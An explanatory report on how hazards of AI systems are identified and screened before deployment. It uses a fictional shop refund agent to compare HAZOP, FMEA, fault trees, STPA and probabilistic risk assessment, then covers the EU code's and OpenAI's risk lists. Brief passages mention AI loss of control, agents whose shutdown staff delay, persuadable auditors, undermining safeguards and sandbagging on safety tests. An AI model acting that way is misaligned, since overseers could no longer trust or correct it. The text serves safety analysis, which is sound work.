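# Identifying and screening hazards before an AI system is deployed, and where this fails

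## Hazards, harm pathways and screening: the basic terms

Before a company releases an AI system, somebody has to work out how the system could hurt people. The first step is *hazard identification*, which means listing the potential sources of harm, and the ways each of them could lead to harm, before anyone judges how likely they are. The next step is *screening*, a first decision about which entries on the list need full analysis and which ones the company can set aside. Aviation and nuclear power have long had methods for this kind of work, and researchers have been adapting them to AI.

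Both steps can fail without anyone noticing. The list may omit a problem that later occurs, or an assessor may cross it off for a bad reason. Explaining how this happens requires some basic terms and a small example to apply them to.

### The refund agent

An online shop that sells household goods gets more e-mail than its four customer-service employees can answer. The shop is about to deploy an AI agent, which is a language model that can use software tools to take actions as well as write text. The agent has four tools, which let it read the customer mailbox, search the order database, pay refunds and send replies.

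The agent can search every order the shop has ever taken by order number, e-mail address or customer name. Each record shows the buyer's name, the delivery address, the goods, the price and the delivery date. The agent can refund up to £100 on its own, but larger refunds wait until an employee approves them. The payment system can return money only to the card that paid for the order. The agent sends its replies immediately, without an employee reading them first.

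The intended users are the customers who write in and the employees who work through the queue, but anyone with an email account can write to the mailbox. An *affected party* is anyone the system can harm, whether or not they use it. Here that includes everyone whose name and address are in the database.

### From hazard to harm

ISO 31073, an international vocabulary of risk management that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged, defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm". ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, a guide for people who draft safety standards, uses nearly the same wording. It also defines harm, which ISO 31073 does not, as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

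This definition is deliberately broad. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, uses the same one in its lexicon of risk terms and notes that it is wide, covering products, substances, processes and premises. For an AI system, a hazard can be something the model can do, a way it behaves, or a condition under which people use it.

A hazard causes harm only when something connects it to a person. A *harm pathway* is the chain of events and conditions that leads from a hazard to harm to someone. Each event or condition in the chain is a *link*, and if any link is missing, the pathway stops. In the refund agent example, the hazard is that the agent can search everyone's orders and will answer anyone.

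1. *Request.* A man writes to the shop from his own e-mail account. He gives his former partner's name and asks when the order will arrive.
2. *Lookup.* The agent searches by name and opens her record, which contains the address she moved to when she left him.
3. *Missing check.* Nobody and nothing asks the man to show that the order is his.
4. *Disclosure.* The agent's reply contains the delivery date and also the delivery address.
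5. *Visit.* The man goes to the address.
6. *Injury.* He attacks her.

Removing any one of these stops this pathway, though he might still find her through a different one. No refund is paid, and the woman never wrote to the agent.

ISO 31073 defines an *event* as an occurrence or a change in a particular set of circumstances. The request, the reply and the visit in the chain are all events. The missing check is also an event, because the definition includes something expected that does not happen. This is useful because many software failures consist of a missing step that everyone assumed was there.

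A *consequence* is the outcome of an event, insofar as it affects somebody's objectives, and consequences can cascade. The address in the man's inbox is a consequence of the reply, and the injury is a consequence of the visit. A *control* is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. The shop could restrict the search to orders placed from the sender's own e-mail address, which would prevent the lookup. ISO 31073 cautions that controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect. If the couple used to share an e-mail account and the man still has the password, the restriction would not stop him.

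A *risk source* is any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. A hazard is one kind of risk source. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reserves "hazard" for a property, condition or state that can itself cause harm once something activates it, such as high voltage or a pathogen. It treats ambiguous authority over decisions and poor data as other risk sources, because they generate risk without being harmful in themselves. Whether an open order search is a hazard in this sense is debatable, but it belongs on the shop's list either way.

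The two standards differ most in how they define *risk*. Guide 51 defines it as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". That probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm. In the example, exposure is large (every past customer is in the database), the event is probably rare, and the woman can do almost nothing to protect herself because she does not know the e-mail exists.

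In ISO 31073, by contrast, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. An organisation deciding whether to enter a new market can use that definition. Its drawback for safety work is that the woman's injury is counted only if somebody has included her among the parties whose needs the shop's objectives should reflect. Ziosi and colleagues follow the ISO family of standards for the overall structure of the process but give priority to Guide 51 on content, because it concentrates on protecting people from harm. That seems the right choice for the questions that follow, so "risk" below has the Guide 51 meaning.

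### Capability, propensity and affordance

Writers on AI safety sort the sources of risk into three kinds that the older standards do not distinguish. A *capability* is what a model can do when someone uses or prompts it well. A *propensity* is what it tends to do without being asked. An *affordance* is what its surroundings let it do, through tools, permissions and network access.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, contains a long list under these headings, which it describes as non-exhaustive. The capabilities include offensive hacking, persuasion and long-range planning. The propensities include discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and a tendency to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses hallucination as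 its example of a propensity when explaining the code. The affordances and other circumstances include access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of people using the model.

That inventory lists tools twice because the ability to use them is a capability, while access to them is an affordance. A model may be very good at searching databases and still not disclose anyone's address because it has no database to search.

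The shop example involves all three. Reading a message, running a search and writing a polite answer are ordinary capabilities. Volunteering the address when asked only about the date is a propensity. The unrestricted search and the lack of an employee who reads replies are affordances. A test for dangerous capabilities would detect nothing, because no capability in this chain is dangerous. The shop could also remove the hazard, or create a new one by connecting another database, without changing the model.

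Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' safety frameworks mainly cover capabilities and some propensities. Their coverage of affordances and the setting in which people use the model is less systematic.

### Where screening fits

Risk management standards differ in how they carve up the work, but Ziosi and colleagues distil a common sequence of five stages:

- *Planning* settles the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk. The shop decides that it is assessing the agent together with its tools, and writes down what it will not tolerate.
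- *Identification* produces the list of risk sources, events, existing controls and consequences.
- *Analysis* works out how likely and how severe the harm from each entry is.
- *Evaluation* compares those results with the criteria from the planning stage.
- *Mitigation* reduces whatever risk turned out to be unacceptable, after which the assessors go round again.

ISO 31073 and Guide 51 use "risk analysis" differently. In ISO 31073 it comes after identification, while in Guide 51 it covers both identifying hazards and estimating the risk. The ISO 31073 meaning is more convenient because it separates listing hazards from judging them.

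Neither vocabulary has an entry for screening, which comes between identification and analysis. The clearest descriptions come from the assessment of polluted land, where a site may contain dozens of chemicals and assessors want to avoid a full ecological study of each one. *The Role of Screening-Level Risk Assessments and Refining Contaminants of Concern* (2001), a bulletin from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that screening shows whether a detailed assessment is necessary and how much effort it deserves. Screening does not give a definitive estimate of the actual risk, which is left to the full analysis.

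The European Commission code similarly combines light checks with full assessments for AI models. Developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, at chosen points, which can be set by date, stage of development or amount of training compute. Depending on the results, they broaden or deepen the assessment. In general, they must still complete the full process before they put the model on the market. So while a screen on polluted land can end the inquiry, a light check under the code mostly serves to flag, between full assessments, that a model needs a closer look.

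### The two errors

A screen can go wrong by keeping an empty hazard or by setting aside a real one.

Suppose someone at the shop worries that a thief could persuade the agent to send refunds to the thief's own bank account. The payment system can return money only to the card that paid, so a step in this pathway is impossible. If the assessor overlooks that fact and keeps the hazard, an analyst spends a day on it, discovers how the payment system works, and crosses it off. The analyst has then corrected the assessor's mistake, and everyone can see the correction.

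Suppose the assessor looks at the order search and reasons that replies go only to customers, who already know their own addresses, so no private information can reach a stranger. This is a *rule-out*, a conclusion that the shop can set a hazard aside because a necessary link is absent. Here the conclusion is false, because anyone can write to the mailbox. The shop is unlikely to discover the mistake, since the hazard gets no analysis or control and no employee watches for it. In the shop's files, the entry looks the same as one that an assessor dropped for good reasons. Even after the attack, the shop may hear nothing, because the victim doesn't know how the man found her.

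The procedure for polluted land shows the asymmetry. According to NAVFAC (2012), the US Navy's facilities engineering command, the screen ends with a decision that either the site poses no unacceptable ecological risk and the assessment is complete, or the remaining chemicals go forward to a fuller study. The fuller study re-examines any harmless chemical sent forward by mistake, but that assessment has no later step to catch a harmful chemical dropped by mistake.

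The usual remedy is to bias the screen deliberately towards keeping hazards. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Screening-Level Problem Formulation*, when assessors lack information about a particular site, they should assume values that consistently err towards overestimating the risk. Otherwise, they could not defend a decision to drop a chemical or an exposure pathway. This bias also sends more false alarms to the next stage, and a screen that is biased enough keeps every hazard and saves no work.

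It is also less obvious how to bias a screen towards caution for an AI agent. For a chemical, an assessor can raise the estimates of exposure and toxicity. For the refund agent, the nearest equivalent is a pessimistic assumption, such as "the agent will tell anyone who asks whatever the search returns". An assessor who makes that assumption will keep the order search in the assessment, but someone has to think of the assumption first.

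A screen works only on harm pathways already on the list, so tilting it cannot make up for those that are missing. *Coverage* is the share of real harm pathways that the list contains, and nobody can determine it from the list alone. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards, and a note to that entry in ISO 31073 acknowledges that it can include risk nobody has identified. In Guide 51, "safe" means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. The guide treats the popular reading, protection from all hazards, as a misunderstanding.

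### Why a general-purpose model is hard to scope

How good a list of hazards can be depends on how well its makers understand the product. In Guide 51's procedure, they first identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and others whom the product affects. They then identify the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, based on ordinary human behaviour. Finally, they look for hazards at each stage of the product's life, from installation to disposal. This works very well for a kettle because it has a simple use, boiling water. A careful person can list hazards such as people overfilling it and children pulling on the cord, and will eventually start to run out of new ones.

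A general-purpose model has no such centre. The same model can draft contracts, tutor children and handle refunds. Its developer does not know which databases a shop will later connect to it, and the shop usually knows little about how the developer trained it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies reuse and adapt these models across sectors until it is hard to distinguish producers from users, and that no standard method exists for listing what depends on what. They argue that blind spots form where one party's product connects to another's, as it does in the order search.

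AI developers also have less accident history to consult than makers of established products. Databases of AI incidents exist, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that many rely on voluntary reports, so they may reflect what attracted attention more than what is common or severe.

The European Commission code partly bridges the gap. It applies to model developers and not to systems like the shop's agent, but under it, developers should consider the other software their model may be built into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A developer can surely foresee that shops will connect models to order databases, but a search by name in a shop where nobody reads the replies is much harder to foresee.

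The shop's agent has one intended use, but its mailbox accepts any text and the underlying model can respond to nearly all of it, so the shop's job is harder than it looks on paper. A customer who writes about a refund for a cleaning product may also ask whether it is safe to mix with bleach, and the agent may well answer.

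## Techniques for listing the ways a system could cause harm

A team can easily overlook the customer who asks about bleach, because nothing in the shop's plans for its agent involves chemistry. Anyone who lists that hazard probably thought of it by luck. Older industries use techniques that depend less on luck. In most of these techniques, a team divides the system into pieces and asks the same questions about each one. The pieces can be steps in a process, components, events in a chain, or commands that one part gives another. The team will probably miss any hazard that belongs to none of the chosen pieces.

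### Guidewords and what-if questions

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. The team goes through the design section by section and writes down what the designers intend to happen in each. It then combines each intention with a fixed set of guidewords, such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*. For a pipe that should carry coolant, "no" could mean an empty pipe and "reverse" could mean backflow. For every deviation that could occur, the team records causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

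Suppose the shop's team starts with the agent's outgoing replies and writes the intention as "the agent tells buyers what they ask about their own orders". Five guidewords give these rows:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent sends no reply | The message lands in the spam folder | A buyer who reported a burning smell from a heater goes on using it |
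| Part of | The reply confirms a refund but leaves out a warning to unplug the heater | The buyer asked only about money | The same |
| Reverse | The reply assures the buyer that the heater is safe | The model guesses | The same, with more confidence |
| As well as | The reply gives the delivery address as well as the date | The search returns the whole record | The buyer reads her own address |
| Other than | The reply goes to someone other than the buyer | Anyone can write to the mailbox | A stranger learns when a parcel is due |

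The last two rows together describe the attack on the woman who had moved. Each looks minor alone, because a buyer already knows her own address and a stranger can do little with a delivery date. HAZOP teams normally consider deviations one at a time, so they could record both rows and still miss the danger of combining them.

The method also needs a stated intention, because it looks for deviations from one. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set HAZOP aside for this reason when they looked for ways to analyse an AI coding agent used internally by its developer. They argue that it suits well-defined steps with a clear purpose, not situations with an adversary. Nobody at the shop wrote down an intention about chemistry. The guideword "other than" could cover the bleach question, but it is too broad to suggest what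 to look for.

The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is quicker and looser. A facilitator prepares headings such as people, information, timing and equipment. Under each heading, a group of people with different knowledge of the system propose questions that begin "What if" or "How could". They note the consequences and safeguards, and move to the next heading when they run out of ideas.

How well the structured what-if technique (SWIFT) works depends largely on the mix of people taking part. An employee who has handled a shop's holiday orders might ask, "What if the order was a gift?" The record would then hold the address of someone who never dealt with the shop, filed under the buyer's name, and a safeguard designed around buyers would leave that person out. A group made up only of software engineers might not think of this.

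### Failure modes

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a parts list. For each component, the analyst writes down the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure and how anyone would notice. Many teams also score the rows for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to rank them. For the refund agent, the rows might begin like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | How the shop would notice |
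|---|---|---|---|
| Order search | Returns a different buyer with the same name | The reply contains the wrong person's details | Only if the reader complains |
| Payment system | Pays the same refund twice | The shop loses up to £100 | In the accounts |
| Approval step | Lets through a refund above £100 | The shop loses more | In the accounts |
| Mail tool | Sends a reply to the wrong address | A stranger reads a customer's message | Only if someone complains |

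These rows are useful, and they include a hazard that the HAZOP rows lack, the shared name. But the attack on the woman involves no failure of this kind. The search found the right record, the mail tool delivered the reply, and the model gave a polite and accurate answer. Even if an analyst added "discloses too much" as a failure mode of the model, that would not cover the case where the man asks outright which address the parcel is going to, because the model would then disclose exactly what he asked for. The shop never built an identity check, so the parts list does not include one.

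### Trees, bow ties and fishbones

A *fault tree* runs backward from the harm. The analyst puts the harm at the top and works out what must have happened first, joining causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. Take the event "a man learns his former partner's address from the shop":

- *A*: he writes from his own account.
- *S*: the search covers orders other than the sender's.
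- *B*: he writes from an account that he and the buyer used to share.
- *N*: nothing else checks who he is.
- *R*: the reply includes the address.

According to the tree, the event occurs when ((*A* and *S*) or *B*) and *N* and *R* hold. Two combinations are sufficient for the event and contain no unnecessary element: {*A*, *S*, *N*, *R*} and {*B*, *N*, *R*}. Engineers call these *minimal cut sets*. They make it easy to see how much a safeguard achieves. Restricting the search to the sender's own orders removes *S*, which blocks only the first combination. Keeping addresses out of replies removes *R*, which blocks both. If an analyst forgot the shared account, the tree would omit *B*, and restricting the search would seem to prevent the event entirely.

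An *event tree* runs forward from a first failure through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch. Suppose that each year 20 replies containing an address go to someone other than the buyer. One recipient in 50 means harm, half of those did not already know the address, and one in four of the remainder goes there:

20 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05 visits a year, or one every twenty years.

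These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody at the shop could supply them. Each probability must also take account of the answers before it. For example, people who mean harm may write in because they have lost track of someone. In that case the 0.5 should be close to 1, and the visits would happen about once every ten years.

A *bow tie* puts the two directions in one diagram. The unwanted event is in the middle, its causes are on the left, and its consequences are on the right. The analyst then adds the controls that could prevent the event or limit the damage. More elaborate versions also show whatever could weaken a control, such as the shared password. For the shop, the event is "a reply gives a buyer's address to somebody else". There are a few possible controls on the left side. The diagram is useful here because it shows that the right side has none, since nothing alerts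 the woman or anyone who could help her once the reply has gone.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for use by companies that aim to build AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. They recommend bow tie diagrams because they are simple and quick, but caution that drawing one often just makes explicit what people already know. They consider fault trees and event trees too simplistic on their own for catastrophic AI risks, because they reduce complicated causes to linear sequences of yes-or-no events.

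They have a similar reservation about the *fishbone diagram*. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the head of the fish, draws a bone for each category of cause, such as people, equipment and methods, and asks "why?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. If the analyst leaves out a category, the diagram will miss its causes. The diagram also has no good way to show feedback. Suppose the agent's refund recommendations are usually right, so employees check them less carefully. They then catch fewer errors, which makes the agent look more reliable, so they check even less. A fishbone could list each of these facts, but it would not show the feedback loop that makes them dangerous.

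Carlucci and colleagues go further and object that fault trees, event trees and bow ties trace harm to the failure of individual parts and to a clear triggering event. This seems too strong for fault trees. None of the conditions in the address tree is a breakdown, and an analyst can put any condition under an AND gate. But nothing in a fault tree prompts the analyst to look for conditions other than breakdowns.

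### STPA: looking at control instead of failure

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, provides such a prompt. Analysts treat safety as a control problem. People and machines give commands, receive feedback and try to keep the system out of dangerous states, and harm follows when that control is inadequate. The analysis has four stages.

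*Losses and hazards.* The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent. For the shop, these could be that someone is injured (L1), that private information reaches the wrong person (L2), and that the shop or a customer loses money (L3). They then list the hazards, which the handbook defines as system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This definition is narrower than "a potential source of harm", so "hazardous state" is a clearer name. One example is "a reply to one person contains another person's details", which can lead to L1 and L2. The corresponding safety constraint is that the agent must not send such a reply.

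*Control structure.* Next they draw who controls what, and what each controller learns in return.

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the agent's tools, search range and refund limit | Agent | Complaints, if anyone complains |
| Employee | Approves or refuses refunds above £100 | Agent | The agent's summary of the case |
| Agent | Searches orders | Database | The full order record |
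| Agent | Pays refunds | Payment system | Confirmation of payment |
| Agent | Sends replies | Whoever wrote in | Another e-mail, if the person writes back |

Even before the next stage, the last column is revealing. Nobody receives a report of which records the agent opens or what it writes.

To find *unsafe control actions*, the analysts consider four possibilities for each command: the controller does not give it, gives it when it causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

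| Control action | Not given | Given, with harm | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends a reply | A buyer who reports a burning smell hears nothing | The reply gives a buyer's address to someone else | The agent promises a refund before an employee has decided | – |
| Employee approves a large refund | A buyer waits for money the shop owes | The employee approves a false claim | The employee approves before the goods come back | – |
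| Manager lets the agent search orders | The agent cannot find a genuine order | The search covers everyone's orders | The manager narrows the search only after a complaint | The search still covers orders too old for any refund |

The search exposes people who last bought something ten years ago, a hazard that first appears in the bottom right-hand cell. The agent gains nothing from searching back that far.

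*Causal scenarios.* Finally, the analysts work out why an unsafe action would occur. The agent might send the address because its instructions treat everyone who writes in as the buyer. The search might return a full record without showing whether the sender matches it. The manager might believe that employees see the replies, when employees see only large refunds.

No part of the software has to malfunction in these scenarios. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that, in AI systems generally, surrounding conditions can produce an unsafe action and a loss even when every component in a control loop works properly.

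The weak spot is the control structure drawn above, which leaves out the woman because she neither gives nor receives commands. She enters the analysis only if someone had her in mind when defining L1 and L2. An analyst who took "loss" to mean only the shop's losses could complete all four stages correctly and never consider her.

### What STPA has found in frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tries the method on an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so automated monitors and a human auditor check its work. The scenario comes from another group's sketch of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

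Mylius listed six possible losses and fourteen entities, ranging from the developer who sets the tasks to the public internet. He took eighteen hazardous states from a threat model that he assumed already existed. He then focused on the loss of the company's intellectual property. He picked four unsafe control actions to illustrate the last stage and gave one causal scenario for each.

An ordinary engineering review could have found some of these problems, such as a software bug and the lack of any check that an operation had finished. The more interesting problems are organisational. Staff who detect a problem may delay shutting the agent down because a research deadline is close, or may lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. The human auditor may be open to persuasion, although the design assumes that the auditor's judgement is sound.

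Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. His example shows that STPA can identify causes, but it is weaker evidence about what other methods miss, because he did not run an unstructured analysis of the same set-up and the safety case sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have reached similar results. Since he assumed the eighteen hazardous states at the start, the exercise provides little evidence about whether STPA would have found them.

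Mylius gives no figure for how much work his own analysis took, but he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That pilot was about the reliability of Google's services, so it is only a rough guide to the work needed to analyse an AI agent. Mylius expects that developers could reuse parts of an analysis for other products, and he thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks.

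He considers the objections that STPA is slow, expensive and subjective, and that AI companies lack people who know it. He responds to the concern about subjectivity by arguing that numbers may be no better where data are sparse and no precedent exists. He recommends a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat, track the cost and compare their results with the company's existing list, a comparison his own demonstration lacks.

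Carlucci and colleagues later applied STPA to a similar case, a coding agent inside a generic AI developer that they reconstructed from public documents. They also defined six losses, but only eight hazardous states. The two analyses differ in purpose and level of detail, so the difference in counts doesn't cleanly measure how much the analysts disagree. Still, Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are designed to make such judgements open to audit. This defence is fair, but an auditor can more easily question a component shown on the diagram than notice one that was left out.

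They also used two related methods. In the first, they read developers' published safety frameworks and other public documents as a description of who is meant to control what. The documents named no person or body to carry out four control actions, including pausing or restricting a model, though they did name someone who could expand a deployment. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have people responsible for these four actions without naming them in public documents. The shop could likewise check whether anyone is responsible for taking tools away from the agent, since the manager can add them.

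The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) deals with slow drift. Analysts describe how each task varies in daily practice and look for variations that reinforce one another, even when no distinct failure has occurred. The method suits the case of the employees who check refunds less and less carefully.

Mylius suggests that language models could do part of an STPA, because the method divides the work into small tasks that people can check afterwards. Such a tool would have hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to this kind of tool and identifies an unlogged model call, a report released with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

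Whether STPA finds more causes of harm than older techniques is still unsettled. Koessler and Schuett report its inventors' claim that it does, but add that it may find different causes rather than more of them. They advise companies to start with a bow-tie analysis and use STPA for the complicated parts, which seems about right for a company with four employees.

### Taxonomies and repositories

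People who already have a list of risks can sort it into a taxonomy and look for gaps. Koessler and Schuett describe a grid by Google DeepMind researchers that pairs the technical sources of an AI system's unwanted goals with the routes to catastrophe. Some cells had no example in the literature, which showed readers where to look for further risks.

The shop could make a table with its agent's four tools as rows and the groups of people the agent affects as columns: buyers, gift recipients, employees and outsiders. Most of the sixteen cells are quick to fill. The cell for refunds and employees takes longer, because someone has to realise that if the agent refuses a buyer a refund, the buyer may get angry at the next employee who answers.

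Taxonomies usually aim to cover everything with categories that do not overlap. A filled grid therefore looks complete, even though it contains only combinations of the headings its makers chose. The shop's grid has no cell for a harm that needs two tools, such as a search followed by a reply. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett warned that any given taxonomy will most likely miss something. They advised companies to keep at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risks and to review them every three to six months. At the time, they found no public information on whether the leading companies had any such classification.

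A team can use a repository of risks or past incidents as a checklist, considering whether each entry could happen in its own system. The AI Risk Repository lists risks from AI, and MITRE ATT&CK lists the methods of computer attackers. Repositories bring in other people's experience, which a small organization badly needs, but they contain only what somebody has recorded.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

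Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely sequences of events are to damage a reactor core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, combine this approach with a large taxonomy and provide a spreadsheet that guides assessors through it. They choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

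Their taxonomy divides an AI system and its surroundings into four kinds of "aspect": capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains (the parts of life that harm affects). Each kind branches through four further levels down to individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to give broad coverage, but the lowest contains only examples, so assessors must add hazards for their own system.

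For the refund agent, the most useful heading is "domain knowledge". The model has some knowledge of household chemistry, whether or not the shop wants it to. An assessor who works through the headings has to consider what could follow from that, and so lists the bleach question without relying on luck.

Assessors examine each aspect in three ways:

- *Bottleneck analysis* holds everything else fixed and raises one aspect to the highest level that is plausible for the system. If the order search became as broad as the shop might ever make it, what new harm would become possible?
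- *Competence-incompetence analysis* separates harm that comes from doing something well from harm that comes from doing it badly. Finding the woman's address is competent, while wrong advice about bleach is incompetent.
- *Interaction analysis* takes aspects in pairs. This could catch the search and the reply, which the shop's grid missed. Larger combinations quickly become too numerous to go through, so for those the assessors fall back on known and imagined threats.

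They then build pathways in both directions. *Forward chaining* starts from an aspect, such as the order search, and follows its consequences step by step. *Backward chaining* starts from an impact, such as bodily injury, and works out what would have to happen first. Older techniques are still useful within this larger framework, since event trees help with forward chaining and fault trees with backward chaining.

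Wisakanto and colleagues also list "propagation operators", which describe how a risk spreads or changes between steps. One is *correlation*. If hundreds of shops buy the same agent, they all have the same gap, and an incident that is rare at any one shop may be common across the country.

For likelihood, the assessors break a pathway into conditional steps, for example:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

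Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds beyond one in a trillion, rather than trying to give exact probabilities. They also place it in one of six severity bands, and a table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. They must write down their evidence, their assumptions, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. Team members first make their own estimates, then compare their reasoning where they diverge. The team keeps the highest estimate that survives the comparison, and the summary reports the maximum for each group of aspects, so that averaging cannot hide a serious scenario.

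The bands imply less precision than a figure like 0.037, but uncertainty still accumulates when the estimates are multiplied. If the estimate for each of three steps could be off by a factor of ten, the product could be off by a factor of a thousand.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge most of the framework's weaknesses. Estimates for unprecedented events are subjective, hard to validate and perhaps not reproducible. A thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise. The ready-made categories and examples may anchor assessors and keep them from imagining unusual risks, and the method cannot fully address risks that nobody has conceived of. It also has no fixed rule for when to stop looking, so assessors decide when they have sampled an aspect enough and record their reasons. The spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing when the paper appeared. Outside experts liked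 the approach, but their approval does not show that it finds more hazards than a simpler method would.

### The refund agent's list

Merging the results and removing duplicates gives the shop a first list.

| Hazard | How someone comes to harm | Technique that yields it |
|---|---|---|
| The search covers everyone's orders and the agent answers anyone | A man finds and attacks his former partner | Fault tree, STPA |
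| Two buyers share a name | The reply sends one buyer's address to the other | FMEA |
| Gift orders contain the address of someone who is not the buyer | Safeguards for buyers leave the recipient exposed | SWIFT |
| The search includes very old orders | The agent discloses the details of people who left the shop years ago | STPA |
| The agent ignores or mishandles a report of a dangerous product | The buyer goes on using it and suffers burns | HAZOP, STPA |
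| The model answers questions about chemicals | A customer mixes two cleaners and inhales the gas | Aspect taxonomy |
| Employees check the agent's refund summaries less and less | The shop pays false claims | FRAM |
| The agent refuses refunds | An angry buyer abuses an employee | Grid of tools and people |
| The payment system repeats a refund | The shop loses money | FMEA |
| A thief asks for a refund to his own bank account | The shop loses money | SWIFT |

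The thief is still on the list, although the payment system can return money only to the card that paid. Removing him is part of screening. If the team had quietly dropped him while collecting ideas, the shop would have no record of why, and nobody would think to reconsider him when the shop changed its payment system.

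## Which hazards safety frameworks and laws put on the list

The company that built the shop's model keeps its own list of hazards, which includes almost nothing from the shop's list. Developers of the most capable models, known as *frontier* models, publish safety frameworks that concentrate on catastrophes such as biological attacks. An injury to one woman is far too small to be included. European law covers a wider range of hazards, but it too barely applies to the refund agent.

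### Four compulsory risks and an open search

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign the European Commission code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code combines a fixed list with an open search. The fixed list has four entries, and every signatory must assess all of them:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* risks, usually shortened to CBRN: the model helps to bring about an attack or an accident.
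- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For the open search, a developer compiles its own list of candidate risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, public mental health, non-human welfare, and concentration of power. The developer must consider past incidents and near misses, what it has learned from monitoring models already on the market, and relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these rules. It then examines the nature and sources of each candidate and decides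 which are *systemic*.

The duties in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply only to systemic risks, so deciding whether a risk is systemic acts as a screen. A systemic risk must have three essential characteristics. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Six other characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, also count, but the code doesn't assign them weights.

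Emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, belongs under public mental health. It could affect millions of people through hundreds of companion apps, so it plausibly has two of the essential characteristics. But people also grow attached to chatbots that run on older and weaker models. A developer could therefore argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and drop it, even if its own model made the problem worse. This argument is harder to defend because signatories agree to interpret doubtful cases in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is. Still, outsiders might never learn that a developer had used the argument. Developers must keep track of the key decisions in their assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, but they need to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

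For every risk that remains, the developer writes scenarios describing how it could happen. One scenario for cyber offence might begin with a small criminal group that could not find flaws in hospital software without the model's help. Scenarios break a broad risk into steps that evaluators can test. The code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as they are "appropriate". A developer that writes only the hospital scenario may test it thoroughly but never consider an attack that the model starts by itself.

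The code also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted, but this testing happens at the analysis stage, when they are already studying a risk from the list. An entirely new kind of risk is more likely to reach the list through an incident, or because someone was watching for it. In a statement published with the code, the experts who chaired its drafting wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a foresight unit.

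### The companies' own lists

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which addresses the most serious risks, has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tests for these before each deployment that the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a capability threshold.

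Five "research" categories get further study but no thresholds of this kind. They are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological capabilities, and *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. Sandbagging could make the tests for every other hazard useless, though it would not injure anyone directly.

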